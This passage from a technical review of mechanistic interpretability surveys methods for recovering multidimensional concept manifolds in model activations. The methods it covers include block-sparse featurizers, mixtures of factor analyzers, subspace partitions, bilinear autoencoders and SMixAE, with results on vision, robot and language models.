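Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping "a workaround, not a solution", mainly because many atoms respond to more than one thing (mixed selectivity), which obscures the pattern of joint activity. For example, an atom might cover the high end of both the temperature and age scales. The Louvain algorithm assigns each atom to exactly one community, so one of the two manifolds would lose a piece. With many such atoms, the two manifolds might merge. No grouping method can fully fix this, because the atom itself mixes the two concepts.

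Goodfire, where much of this work was done, also doubts that processing an autoencoder's atoms after training is the most efficient approach, and noted in a later post that the Ising model needs extra computation. Fel and colleagues argue that tiling is the predictable result of looking for single directions when the concepts are curved, and they change the training method instead.

The advantage of regrouping is that it can reuse existing dictionaries. Engels and colleagues used a public autoencoder for GPT-2 but had to train their own for Mistral. Saving the activations for one billion tokens took about 60 hours, and training on them took another 36. If a public dictionary's atoms are already labeled, the labels can also help identify a group. For example, someone who saw Goodfire's cold-weather and extreme-heat atoms in the same community would quickly suspect a temperature scale.

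Inspecting the groups still takes a lot of work. For Mistral, each plot took up to 20 minutes to compute, and the researchers looked through roughly 2,000 of them by hand.

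## Learning multidimensional blocks directly

A sparse autoencoder selects directions individually, so any grouping has to happen after training. Fel and colleagues build the grouping into training with a block-sparse featurizer. Its dictionary consists of blocks, each a small set of directions that spans a subspace, and it switches all the directions in a block on or off together. A block of three directions can represent any curve or surface that fits in three dimensions, including the full circle formed by the days of the week.

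The dictionary contains G blocks of b directions each. For an activation x, the encoder computes b coefficients for every block, written z_g, and keeps only the k blocks whose coefficients have the largest norm (the length of z_g as a vector). The decoder adds up what remains:

x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G D_G

Here D_g holds the directions of block g, and z_g is zero for all but k blocks. With b = 1, this is a top-k autoencoder whose coefficients may be negative. Training minimises the reconstruction error and needs no labels.

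### Why the penalty counts blocks

Fel and colleagues derive the method from the additive mixture of manifolds and also assume that each manifold lies in a flat subspace of b dimensions. This assumption limits the embedding dimension as well as the intrinsic dimension.

Suppose the dictionary is known and an activation x is the sum of a few block contributions plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Each block g has a coefficient vector z_g with a "spike-and-slab" prior. With probability 1 − p, the block is off and z_g is exactly zero (the spike). With probability p, it is on and z_g is drawn uniformly from a b-dimensional ball of volume V (the slab). The aim is to find the most probable coefficients given x.

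Taking negative logarithms turns the product of probabilities into a sum of costs. The noise contributes ‖x − zD‖²/(2σ²). A block that is off contributes −log(1 − p), and a block that is on contributes −log p + log V, wherever in the ball it lies. Switching a block on therefore adds log[(1 − p)V/p]. Multiplying everything by σ² and dropping the constants leaves

½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log[(1 − p)V/p]

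Turning a concept on adds a penalty that doesn't depend on the concept's position. For example, with σ² = 1, p = 0.01 and a ball of radius 10, the penalty is 7.6 for a one-dimensional block, 12.9 for a three-dimensional block and 22.8 for three separate atoms. So a wide block has a smaller penalty than the atoms it replaces, but it is worth using only if it reduces the error by more than a single atom would.

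The proof covers the choice of blocks from a given dictionary, but it does not show that training will find the right dictionary. The derivation supports penalizing the number of blocks, but it doesn't determine how large the penalty per block, λ, should be in a real model, because λ depends on the units of the coefficients through V. Replacing the flat slab with a Gaussian one gives the same count plus a penalty on large coefficients.

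Selection depends only on the norm of z_g because the axes inside a block are arbitrary. A block with coefficients (3, 4) makes the same contribution as one with rotated axes and coefficients (5, 0). The norm is 5 in both cases, but the number of non-zero coefficients differs. The usual rectifier sets negative coefficients to zero, so the part of the subspace a block could represent would depend on the axes. Block-sparse featurizers therefore use signed coefficients.

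### Three ways to select blocks

Finding the best set of blocks exactly is computationally intractable in general, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximations.

The vanilla version learns its encoder and decoder separately and keeps the k blocks with the largest norm. The Grassmannian version, named after the mathematical term for the set of all subspaces of a given dimension, has no separate encoder. It projects the activation onto each block's subspace and keeps the k largest projections. The directions within a block must be perpendicular and have length 1, and the training code restores this condition every 20 steps. A single learned number corrects the overall scale.

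The group lasso version has no fixed k. It shrinks every block by a learned threshold θ_g:

z_g → max(1 − θ_g/‖z_g‖, 0) z_g

With a threshold of 2, a block of norm 5 keeps its direction but shrinks to norm 3, and a block of norm 1 becomes zero. Training also penalises the sum of the block norms, which reintroduces the shrinkage that top-k autoencoders avoid.

A trained block's norm indicates how strongly the concept is present, much as an atom's coefficient does, and its coefficients give a position within the subspace, which an atom cannot provide. Because the learned axes are arbitrary, Fel and colleagues apply PCA to all the contributions a block makes and read the position in the resulting coordinates. For images, they convert the first three coordinates into a colour and overlay it on each patch. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal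 and Byun show a block for arches whose colour changes gradually from the foot of an arch to its top, in both viaducts and church naves. A person still has to look at these pictures to work out what the block represents.

### Recovering known manifolds

Fel and colleagues built synthetic data from 128 shapes in a 128-dimensional space, half of them line segments and half curved. Each data point was the sum of points from four shapes. For each shape, they found the block whose activity best predicted when the shape was present, and measured how well that block alone reconstructed the shape's contribution. The three versions of the block method scored 0.93–0.97, close to the 0.99 of an oracle that knew the true subspaces. An ordinary autoencoder scored 0.53, even though it could use its best atoms for each shape, as many as the shape's embedding dimension. Two mixture-based featurizers scored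 0.38 and 0.71.

This test favours blocks because the data follow the additive mixture the method was derived from. The scores also come from the best settings in a sweep. For the vanilla version, these settings included the true number of active shapes, which nobody knows for a real model.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran an independent test on similar data. They trained Grassmannian featurizers with 256 blocks of three directions, and an autoencoder with the same number of parameters. They then gave the autoencoder a second chance by regrouping its atoms after training, using two methods based on when the atoms fire. In one dataset the shapes occurred independently, and in the other some shapes tended to occur together. The table gives the average R² for recovering a shape:

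| Method | Independent shapes | Correlated shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, single atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Autoencoder, atoms regrouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Autoencoder, atoms regrouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Regrouping atoms recovers much of what the autoencoder had split up, but works less well when concepts are correlated, because atoms from different shapes then fire together. Partial correlation degrades less because, like the Ising couplings, it discounts indirect links between atoms. The featurizer's score does not change, since it does not have to infer which directions belong together from their joint activity.

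The blocks' score of 0.77 is well below those that Fel and colleagues reported, perhaps partly because it comes from one fixed setting rather than the best of many. Jerpelea and Ananthram say they also tried to regroup atoms from autoencoders trained on vision models, including with an Ising-style analysis, "without great success". The comparison has not yet been done for language models. Layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B would be a good place to do it, because Bhalla and colleagues have labelled data there for nine manifolds.

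### Manifolds that split and blocks that merge

A single block can hold a whole manifold, but training doesn't always put it there. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten featurizers that differed only in their random initialization. Segments, spheres, helices and tori almost always ended up in a single block. Other shapes took one block in some runs and two in others, and in some runs even eight blocks did not reach an R² of 0.8. Every shape fitted into one block in at least one run.

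The number of blocks made little difference. Shapes split with 128, 256 and 512 blocks, although 128 was enough for exactly one per shape. Raising k, the number of active blocks, made the splitting worse, and at k = 8, twice the true number, every shape split. This resembles the dilution that autoencoders show when too many atoms are active. It is a serious problem for real models, where a researcher has to guess k.

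Two blocks that share a shape usually cover nearly perpendicular parts of it, rather than different regions as an autoencoder's tiles do. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to respond to the shape around the third pass through the data. At that point their subspaces overlapped about twice as much as random ones, and then they moved apart. The researchers suspect that each block learns from the activations on which it fires, which reinforces whatever distinguishes it from the other, but they say they do not fully understand the process.

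The proposed remedy is a selection rule called Tournament Top-K. It goes through the blocks from largest norm to smallest and accepts each one unless the directions it uses overlap by more than 0.1 with those of a block already accepted. If they do, the rule skips the new block and records a win for the accepted one. It stops after accepting k blocks. Two blocks that share a shape can no longer fire together, so each has to learn to reconstruct the whole shape by itself, and their subspaces become more alike. Once their overlap passes 0.5, the block with more wins keeps the shape permanently. The tournament starts only after about 16 passes through the data, because many pairs of blocks that overlap early on later settle on different shapes.

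On the correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. However, the thresholds were tuned to synthetic shapes in random subspaces. In a real model, two distinct concepts might share some directions, and the rule could suppress one of them whenever both are present.

Jerpelea and Ananthram also found that when every block was three-dimensional, a single block could represent up to three unrelated line segments. To match blocks to the shapes they represent, they tried a dictionary of mixed sizes (128 blocks of one dimension, 38 of two and 90 of three). With the ordinary selection rule, the larger blocks had larger norms and were selected too often. Correcting for size caused the one-dimensional blocks to be selected too often, and two further schemes also failed. The right assignment of shapes to blocks would have given a lower loss than equal-sized blocks,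 but training could not reach it because moving a shape from one block to another first raises the loss for a long time.

The same merging occurred in a block version of the crosscoder, a featurizer that learns one shared set of coefficients for two models to compare them. A shape found only in one model often shared a block with a shape found only in the other, because the two models' decoders could use different coordinates of the block. Reserving some blocks for each model made this much rarer.

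A block is therefore only a candidate for a concept. It could hold part of one manifold, or several unrelated one-dimensional features. The irreducibility scores of Engels and colleagues could help identify the second case, since independent features in one block should separate under some rotation.

### Counting bits

For real activations there are no true shapes to score against, and reconstruction error can't decide between featurizers. It improves whenever the dictionary has more blocks, more of them are active, or each has more dimensions. Fel and colleagues turn to minimum description length, the principle that the best description of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits. They imagine sending an activation to a receiver and count the bits needed to reach a fixed accuracy:

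L = log₂(G choose k) + bits for the coefficients + bits for the residual + a share of the dictionary

The first term is the length of the code that identifies the active blocks, where "G choose k" is the number of ways to pick k blocks out of G. The residual is whatever the reconstruction misses. The length of the code for the dictionary is spread over all the activations.

A block code needs fewer bits to identify which directions are active. Picking out 16 active blocks from 4,096 takes about 148 bits. If each block has three directions, an autoencoder with the same directions has 12,288 atoms and needs 48 active atoms to supply as many coefficients. Identifying those atoms takes about 449 bits. The block code saves 301 bits per activation because each block label covers three coefficients. However, it is less flexible because it cannot use one direction from each of 48 different blocks.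 If most concepts were one-dimensional, that loss of flexibility could outweigh the saving.

Fel and colleagues decided how accurate the description should be by rounding the activations of DINOv3, a vision model trained on unlabelled images, more and more coarsely until the model became less useful. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely dropped until R² fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy.

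They then trained 288 featurizers with different settings. At an R² of 0.8, the Grassmannian version needed fewer bits than single directions for every dictionary size and every number of active blocks, and two to four dimensions per block worked best. The result for the vanilla version was weaker because its best block size was between one and three, and a block size of one is just an autoencoder. Fel and colleagues note that the minima are shallow and trust only the general direction of the effect.

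The published curves also don't reflect the 301-bit saving. Along each Grassmannian curve, G and k stay fixed while b changes, so identifying the active blocks takes as many bits as identifying the active atoms, and there are fewer active coefficients with atoms. The gain comes from a smaller residual. Comparing blocks and atoms at equal numbers of active coefficients would test the argument more directly.

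### How many dimensions a concept uses

A block may not use all its dimensions. Fel and colleagues measure how many it uses with the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For a block with b dimensions, the stable rank is 1 when the coefficients vary along a single direction and b when they vary equally along all b dimensions. For DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off between two and four, even with 16-dimensional blocks. The researchers conclude that visual concepts are on average roughly three-dimensional, and suggest that this may reflect the three-dimensional scenes in the images.

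That number is a stable rank, which differs from both the intrinsic and the embedding dimension. For example, the stable rank of a circle with a small ripple is just over two, because the ripple contributes little variance. Fel and colleagues also calculated the effective rank, which is based on how evenly the variance is spread and gives more weight to weak directions. With 16-dimensional blocks, the vanilla and Grassmannian versions had an effective rank of roughly 60 to 66% of the maximum, or about ten dimensions, while the group lasso version had an effective rank below three. So a typical block has a few strong directions and many weaker ones, and "three-dimensional" describes only the strong ones.

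### Curves, sunlight and pretzels

Researchers already partly knew how the image model Inception-v1 represents curves. They had found neurons that each respond to curves at particular orientations, and later work with a sparse autoencoder found features for orientations that the neurons missed. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featurizer with 16-dimensional blocks on the model's activations, and one block stayed active for curves at every orientation.

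They rotated a synthetic curve through 360 degrees and split the block's contribution into waves. The waves with one, two and three cycles per turn carried 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% in total. The two-cycle wave has the same value for a curve and its mirror image half a turn away, which explains why some of the known neurons respond equally to both.

Any signal on a circle can be written as a sum of waves, so the higher-frequency ones might have been noise. To test this, the researchers fed the block a pure one-cycle signal plus random noise with as much energy as the real signal had outside its one-cycle part. Each higher-frequency wave then accounted for only 0.04% of the variance. The network's response contained even more of the two- and three-cycle waves than the block did, so they did not originate in the block. This is good evidence that the block recovered the shape,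 but weaker evidence that the waves serve a purpose of their own, since such waves are expected whenever a finely graded quantity occupies a few dimensions.

In DINOv3, they looked for blocks that track physical properties of a scene. They rendered twelve 3D models, such as a bunny and a teapot, under a moving sun and ranked the blocks by how closely their contributions followed the lighting. On all twelve models, one block tracked the amount of sunlight reaching the object and another tracked the cast shadows. Training used no labels, but the search for these blocks used the sun's position from the renderer as a label. The closest reported match is between brightness and the block's norm, which is a single number, so that match alone does not show that the concept needs several dimensions.

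Fel and colleagues tested whether blocks can control a model by training a featurizer on Stable Diffusion XL, which generates images from text. They asked for a pretzel and held the pretzel block at a chosen position for four generation steps. Different positions gave pretzels with different twists and braids. For hats and cups of coffee, they fitted a curved grid to the positions that occur naturally and generated an image at each grid point. Neighbouring images looked alike, although the grid's axes had no clear meaning. The evidence is only the images, with no score for how well the control worked and no comparable test of single atoms.

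### Adding object labels

Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained blocks on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Ablating and injecting blocks changed the results on labelled images as expected, but they had to ablate quite a few at once, because most features were split among several blocks.

*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* addresses this problem by reintroducing labels, using photographs in which people have outlined objects from 75 categories. For each category, it initializes one block with the strongest directions in the activations of the outlined patches. After some ordinary training, it adds two losses. One rewards a category's chosen block for reconstructing the difference between the object and its background, and the other rewards a block for being active on the object and inactive elsewhere.

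In dictionaries of 4,096 blocks, guidance raised the share of the difference between object and background that the chosen block reconstructed from 21% to 43%, while the variance explained fell from 80% to 77%. In a separate comparison with 75 blocks, a language model judged whether the image regions that activated a block most strongly shared a specific meaning. It found a shared meaning in 93% of pairs for the guided blocks and 60% for the unguided blocks.

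Guidance is needed because sparse blocks and low reconstruction error do not determine which concept goes into which block. It identifies the variable and the inputs where that variable is present, as a hand-built target does, but unlike a hand-built target it does not supply the values that order the points. For example, an outline marks where a bird is but not which way it faces, so the positions inside the block still come from the activations.

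To be useful for discovery, guidance must also help with concepts that nobody has labelled. To test this, the researchers withheld about half of the categories at a time. With thresholds set for about 5% false positives, one guided block detected 66% of the image crops that contained a withheld object, compared with 57% for a block trained without guidance and 59% for one trained with the same object losses but without the special starting point and adaptive weights. The improvement is modest, and the test still used labels after training to pick the block for each withheld category, which would be impossible for a concept that nobody has thought of. The withheld objects could also appear, unlabelled, in the training images.

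### Robots

The largest application so far is to robots. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) studies vision-language-action models, which turn camera images, a written instruction and the robot's state into movements. The researchers trained featurizers on about 52 million activations from 45,344 recorded episodes. To isolate the effect of the blocks, they compared these featurizers with autoencoders that used the same method with a block size of one. With 16-dimensional blocks, the average stable rank was about 5.3, higher than in DINOv3.

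In one experiment, two objects lay at opposite ends of a table and the instruction named one of them. The researchers searched for the smallest set of blocks or atoms that would make the robot reach for the other object, then applied the same set to new scenes. Recovery is the share of the effect they got by replacing the activations entirely:

| What the edit changes | Blocks used | Recovery | Atoms used | Recovery |
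|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object named in the instruction | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Where the objects appear in the image | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| The position the arm aims for | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

Blocks usually need fewer units than atoms, but each of these blocks has three coefficients. The edits to the image used about 61 coefficients with blocks and 36 with atoms, and the atoms also worked better. Blocks had a clearer advantage on a real robot. When the researchers changed the named object throughout a task, the robot picked up the other object and put it in the basket in 93% of 60 trials with blocks and 75% with atoms.

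They also found a block that becomes active when a robot recovers from a failed grasp. They used it to locate such moments in a large set of training demonstrations, then fine-tuned a model so that it did not learn from those moments, which made up 1.38% of the tokens. When an experimenter closed the gripper too early, the new model took an average of 12.9 seconds to reopen it, compared with 3.1 seconds for the unmodified model and 4.3 for a model fine-tuned with random moments removed instead. The new model still completed all 20 ordinary trials. The block had therefore picked out training data with a specific effect on behaviour, but they did not test whether a single atom would have done as well.

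### Language models

Some blocks in the robot models cover language as well as vision. In one model, a single block is active on both pictures of containers and words for them, with different words at different positions. Research on ordinary language models is less advanced.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) applied the same idea to GPT-2 and Mistral-7B in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. They also penalise the sum of each block's singular values, which encourages a block to drop dimensions it doesn't need. This is a less rigid way to get blocks of different sizes than fixing the mixture of sizes in advance.

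They prove a lower bound on how many atoms an autoencoder needs if it may use only k of them for a concept that fills d dimensions. To bring the error down to ε for points at a distance t from the origin, it needs at least

N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

atoms, when k is smaller than d and C is a constant. For a circle with one active atom, d = 2 and k = 1, so the bound doubles each time the error halves. With d = 6 and k = 1, it grows 32-fold. Once k reaches d, six atoms are enough. The theorem requires the concept to fill a solid patch of directions in its subspace, which a circle does in a plane. The curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku does not, since it is a thin line through six dimensions, so the steep growth need not apply to it.

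Dalili and Mahdavi compared how an ordinary autoencoder and their block autoencoder represent the months in Mistral-7B. The main contributions came from twelve atoms in the ordinary autoencoder and from two blocks in theirs. The average positions of the months in the stronger block formed a complete ring in calendar order. In GPT-2, with matched budgets, their blocks predicted individual members of a concept family more accurately from a few coefficients, but reconstructed the activations less well. These results are useful checks on known shapes, but they are not discoveries, because Dalili and Mahdavi used the names of the months to select the blocks.

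A practical difficulty with larger models is that most blocks can go largely unused. The Hugging Face model card *bsf_070926* (asher577, 2026) describes a vanilla featurizer trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B with about 100 million tokens. It had 4,096 blocks of 64 dimensions, with 16 active per token. Only 362 blocks ever fired to a useful extent, and about eight that were almost always on carried roughly half of the energy.

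A second run two days later, *bsf_071226* (2026), kept far more blocks in use. It added a learned bias that favors rarely chosen blocks and holds back those that fire on more than half of all tokens. Of its 2,048 blocks, 1,927 stayed alive, and the strongest carried only 9.3% of the energy. But about 1,700 of them fired on only around one token in 10,000, the rate at which the bias acts to keep a block alive. A language model tested whether a written description of each block predicted the text that activates it. Scores averaged 0.81 across blocks but 0.67 when weighted by how often each block fires, so the descriptions are less predictive for the blocks that fire most often.

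The second run explained 85% of the variance, compared with 80% for an autoencoder with 80 active atoms. But it used 16 blocks of 64 dimensions, or 1,024 coefficients per token, almost 13 times as many as the autoencoder. Blocks this wide could each hold several unrelated concepts, and neither model card reports a search for manifolds inside them.

Fel and colleagues suspect that applying blocks directly to language or video would assume the wrong structure. They argue that concepts that overlap, form hierarchies or unfold over time need a different kind of unit.

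## Other assumptions: regions, partitions and quadratic features

Block-sparse featurizers assume that an activation is a sum of a few points, each from its own small subspace. Other methods start from different assumptions and have been tested mostly on language models. A method's assumptions determine which shapes it can return and which it will break up or miss.

### Mixtures and sums

Suppose a model reads about a hot Friday. Let f be Friday's point on the weekday circle and t the point for "hot" on a temperature curve, and suppose f and t are perpendicular unit vectors. If the model combines concepts by adding their vectors, the activation is f + t, and a method built on sums can recover both concepts at full strength.

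A mixture assumes that each activation comes from exactly one component. When it is unclear which one, the method gives the components probabilities that sum to 1. Suppose one component covers weekdays, another covers temperatures, and both fit the activation f + t equally well, where f is the weekday part and t is the temperature part. Each component then gets a probability of one half, and the reconstruction is ½f + ½t, which has the right direction but half the length. The probabilities are also misleading, because they describe the activation as either a weekday or a temperature when it is both.

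A mixture could avoid the problem with a separate component for every combination, but seven weekdays and ten temperatures would then need 70 components. It could instead use one component per weekday, with temperature as variation inside each. That needs only seven components, but the mixture has to learn temperature seven times, and nothing links the seven versions. This is still a reasonable description if one concept dominates each activation and the others only adjust it.

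### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used a mixture of this kind, an established statistical model called a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). It divides activation space into K regions and describes an activation in region k as

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

Here μ_k is the region's centre, W_k holds a few directions (called loadings), z gives the position along them, and ε is noise. Both z and ε follow normal distributions, so each region is a Gaussian cloud elongated along its loadings. Shafran and colleagues used ten loadings per region. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the loadings require about 41,000 numbers per region, whereas describing the spread of an unrestricted Gaussian would require about 8.4 million.

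Training minimises

−log Σ π_k N(x; μ_k, W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ)

averaged over the activations, where π_k is the overall share of region k, N is the Gaussian density and Ψ is the variance of the noise. An autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation, but this objective rewards the model for assigning high probability to the places where activations actually fall. After training, Bayes' rule gives the probability that each region produced a given activation. As with blocks, rotating the loadings leaves the model unchanged, so only the subspace they span is well defined.

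Shafran and colleagues trained twelve of these mixtures, each with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, on 100 million activations per mixture from two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and two of Gemma-2-2B. Some regions are narrow. One is centred on the word "National", and its loadings separate sports leagues from committees and historic registers. Others cover a broad theme, such as film and television genres. Gemma's regions became mostly narrow as their number increased, but most of Llama's were still broad at 32,000.

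A Gaussian is densest at its centre, so it describes a ring poorly. A mixture could cover the weekday circle with one broad Gaussian, but that would assign the highest probability to the empty middle. It could instead place several Gaussians around the ring, tiling the circle much as an autoencoder does.

Something like this tiling does occur. Happiness and surprise, for example, have separate regions that lie near each other. A language model compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours, and 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour, but only 20% with all three. Shafran and colleagues link regions whose centres are close and explore the resulting graph to recover larger concepts. Sparse autoencoders also need this regrouping step, but here each region has ten dimensions of its own.

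They also compared how much of each decomposition was interpretable. They weighted each part of an activation by its length and found that interpretable parts made up 96% of the total for MFA and 29% for sparse autoencoders. However, the two figures come from different tests. For an activation's position within an MFA region, annotators judged whether its nearest neighbours shared a concept that distant points lacked. For the autoencoders, a language model judged whether each atom's existing label fitted the context, so an interpretable atom could fail because its label was poor.

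### Localisation and steering with regions

A stricter test is whether a method can isolate a variable that the model uses. Shafran and colleagues used a public benchmark that scores whether interventions on a variable change the model's answers as expected. Three of the variables are the continent, country and language associated with a place. The fourth is the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. A mask trained on labels selects which parts of the decomposition to change. The scores are percentages:

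| Model | Variable | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
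| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns its subspace from labels. MFA beats the autoencoders on all eight tasks and comes close to DAS on most of the questions about places. It is far behind DAS on answer position, where it also falls below PCA for Llama. The comparison may slightly favor MFA, because Shafran and colleagues trained it on the benchmark's training examples and took the other methods' scores from published results.

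They then repeated the test on Gemma using only the regions' centres. The scores for places barely changed, but the score for answer position fell from 80% to 39%. So the region an activation falls in carries a good deal of information about the place it describes, while answer position varies within regions. This is good evidence that the local subspaces contain something the model uses.

For steering, they moved activations towards a region's centre:

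x → (1 − α)x + αμ_k

They sampled 250 centres or atoms per setting and continued the prompt "I think that" at 15 steering strengths. A language model rated how well the text expressed the intended concept and how fluent it was. MFA's median score was roughly double that of sparse autoencoders on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at layer 8. Adding regions did not consistently improve the scores. Asking for the concept in the prompt and a supervised steering method called ReFT-r1 both worked better than any of the unsupervised methods.

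These scores cover only the centres and do not measure control along a manifold. Shafran and colleagues do give examples of movement within a region. In the genre region, moving towards the centre promoted words such as "thriller" and "comedy", while moving along one loading promoted "sitcom" and "television".

### A partition into subspaces

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (ICLR 2026) introduced neighbor distance minimization, which divides up the activation space rather than the activations. The method rotates the space and splits it into perpendicular subspaces. Training adjusts the rotation to bring every activation as close as possible to its nearest neighbor within each subspace.

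An example with two circles shows why minimising the distance between nearest neighbours can separate concepts. Suppose 10,000 activations each combine a random hue with a random time of year, and each concept lies on a circle of radius 1 in its own plane. If the partition separates the two planes, each subspace contains a thin ring, and the typical distance to the nearest neighbour is about 0.0003. If it mixes the planes equally, the points in each subspace spread out over a disc, and the typical distance rises to about 0.01. Minimising the distance therefore favours the correct partition. The example depends on the concepts varying independently. If the hue always followed the season, the mixed planes would also contain thin curves, and the distances would favour the correct partition less clearly.

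The method returns whole subspaces, so a researcher would still have to look inside each one for a curve. The paper reports that a subspace tends to encode the same abstract concept across different inputs, so it resembles a variable in a program. In GPT-2, where earlier work had traced some of the model's circuits, the subspaces were strongly connected to the variables in those circuits. In models with about two billion parameters, the method found separate subspaces that control whether information comes from the prompt or from the model's stored knowledge.

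The smallest GPT-2 has 768-dimensional activations, so a partition of them can contain at most 384 perpendicular planes. If superposition is real, a model has more concepts than that, and some must share a subspace. Sharing does little harm when two concepts never occur together, because the union of two thin shapes is still thin. When concepts do occur together, their activations would spread out and fill the subspace. A partition also can't switch a concept off, so every activation has a position in the weekday subspace, even when the text has nothing to do with weekdays.

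### Quadratic features

An atom in a sparse autoencoder responds to a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. On the circle (cos θ, sin θ), any such sum is positive on one half and negative on the other, so a single atom cannot respond equally to all seven weekdays. But x₁² + x₂² equals 1 everywhere on the circle, so a quadratic feature can detect that a weekday is present, whichever day it is.

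Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, built an autoencoder from such features. Each of its units, called latents, multiplies two weighted sums:

f_j(x) = (l_j · x)(r_j · x)

The autoencoder does not rebuild the activation itself. It rebuilds X, the table of products of every pair of coordinates, and its decoder reuses the encoder's weights. For an activation with 1,024 coordinates, X has more than a million entries, but training never has to write them out, because the error expands to

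‖X̂ − X‖² = fᵀ(BBᵀ)f − 2fᵀf + ‖x‖⁴

where f lists the values of the latents, row j of B holds the products of the entries of l_j and r_j, and BBᵀ holds the inner products between latents.

A second term in the objective makes the latents selective. For each latent, it measures how evenly the values are spread over a batch of n activations:

(‖f_j‖₁ / ‖f_j‖₂ − 1) / (√n − 1)

This is 0 if the latent responds to only one activation and 1 if it responds equally to all of them. Multiplying every value by the same number doesn't change it, so this term avoids the shrinkage that the standard sparsity penalty causes.

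In this first version, a latent is a product of only two weighted sums. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of increasing complexity. An atomic latent is the square of one weighted sum. A composite latent combines squares from a shared pool, using only 0.1% of the possible connections. A fully quadratic latent has no such limit. Each latent can be written as z = xᵀWx for some symmetric matrix W, whose main eigenvectors span the subspace the latent responds to. W needs rank 2 for a circle and rank 3 for a sphere. The value z indicates whether the concept is present, and projecting the activation onto the eigenvectors gives its position. The composite version groups directions during training, whereas Bhalla and colleagues grouped them afterwards by analysing when atoms fire.

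Dooms and colleagues trained all three versions on the even-numbered layers of the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. The fully quadratic latents had the lowest reconstruction error, followed by the composite and then the atomic ones. This order is unsurprising, since each version can do everything the more restricted one can. At layer 18, five dimensions captured most composite latents well, whereas the fully quadratic latents used many dimensions. Dooms and colleagues conclude that the low-dimensional structure does not emerge unless training explicitly requires it. The number of dimensions in a latent therefore depends on the training constraint as well as on the concept.

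The plots contain several kinds of shape. In one plot, uses of the word "drug" lie between coffee, smoking and alcohol. Another separates "in" before a time from "in" before a place. In the plot of a latent for references to the United States, the separate tokens of "U.S." form small clusters, with no obvious curve.

Dooms and colleagues also argue that quadratic latents are naturally sparse. They prove that, for a random activation of length 1 with 1,024 coordinates, the chance that a squared projection exceeds 0.5 is about 10⁻⁵⁶ times the chance that an ordinary projection does. Most of this difference arises because a squared projection exceeds 0.5 only when the projection itself exceeds 0.71 in size. If both had to exceed 0.5 before squaring, the quadratic latent would fire twice as often as the ordinary one, because it fires on projections of either sign.

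As with sparse autoencoders, individual latents are less stable than the subspace they span together. When Dooms and colleagues changed only the strength of the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed by 15–50%, while the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity. They calculated both figures from the weights alone.

The method has trouble when several concepts are present. If x = f + t, as for the hot Friday, the table of products is

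xxᵀ = ffᵀ + ttᵀ + (ftᵀ + tfᵀ)

The terms in brackets, called cross terms, belong to neither concept alone. They account for half of the table's squared size when there are two perpendicular concepts of equal strength, and three quarters when there are four such concepts. So the autoencoder must either use latents for pairs of concepts that occur together or leave much of the table unexplained. Dooms and colleagues do describe their latents as patterns of co-occurrence, and they adopt the quadratic picture as a working assumption that experiments still have to test.

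Squaring also discards signs. A latent confined to the plane of a circle centred on the origin has the same value at opposite points, so if summer and winter lay on opposite sides, its value would be the same for both. The projection onto the eigenvectors would still distinguish them. Nobody has yet shown that the model uses the shapes these latents capture, and Dooms and colleagues say the most useful next step is to ablate them.

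### SMixAE and the test on synthetic sums

Francel introduced SMixAE in 2026 to find manifolds in language models. It is a collection of small autoencoders called experts. A shared layer transforms the activation and divides the result among the experts. Each expert compresses its part to a few numbers, and the experts whose compressed vectors have the largest norms reconstruct the activation. Several experts can contribute to the same activation, so the assumption is closer to a sum than to a mixture, despite the method's name. The unit it returns is an expert, whose compressed vector gives a position.

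Fel and colleagues tested both SMixAE and MFA on the same synthetic sums of four out of 128 shapes that they used for blocks. The table gives the average R² for recovering one shape from one unit, before and after they modified each method:

| Method | Original | Modified | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 | Signed values; a fixed number of experts for each activation |
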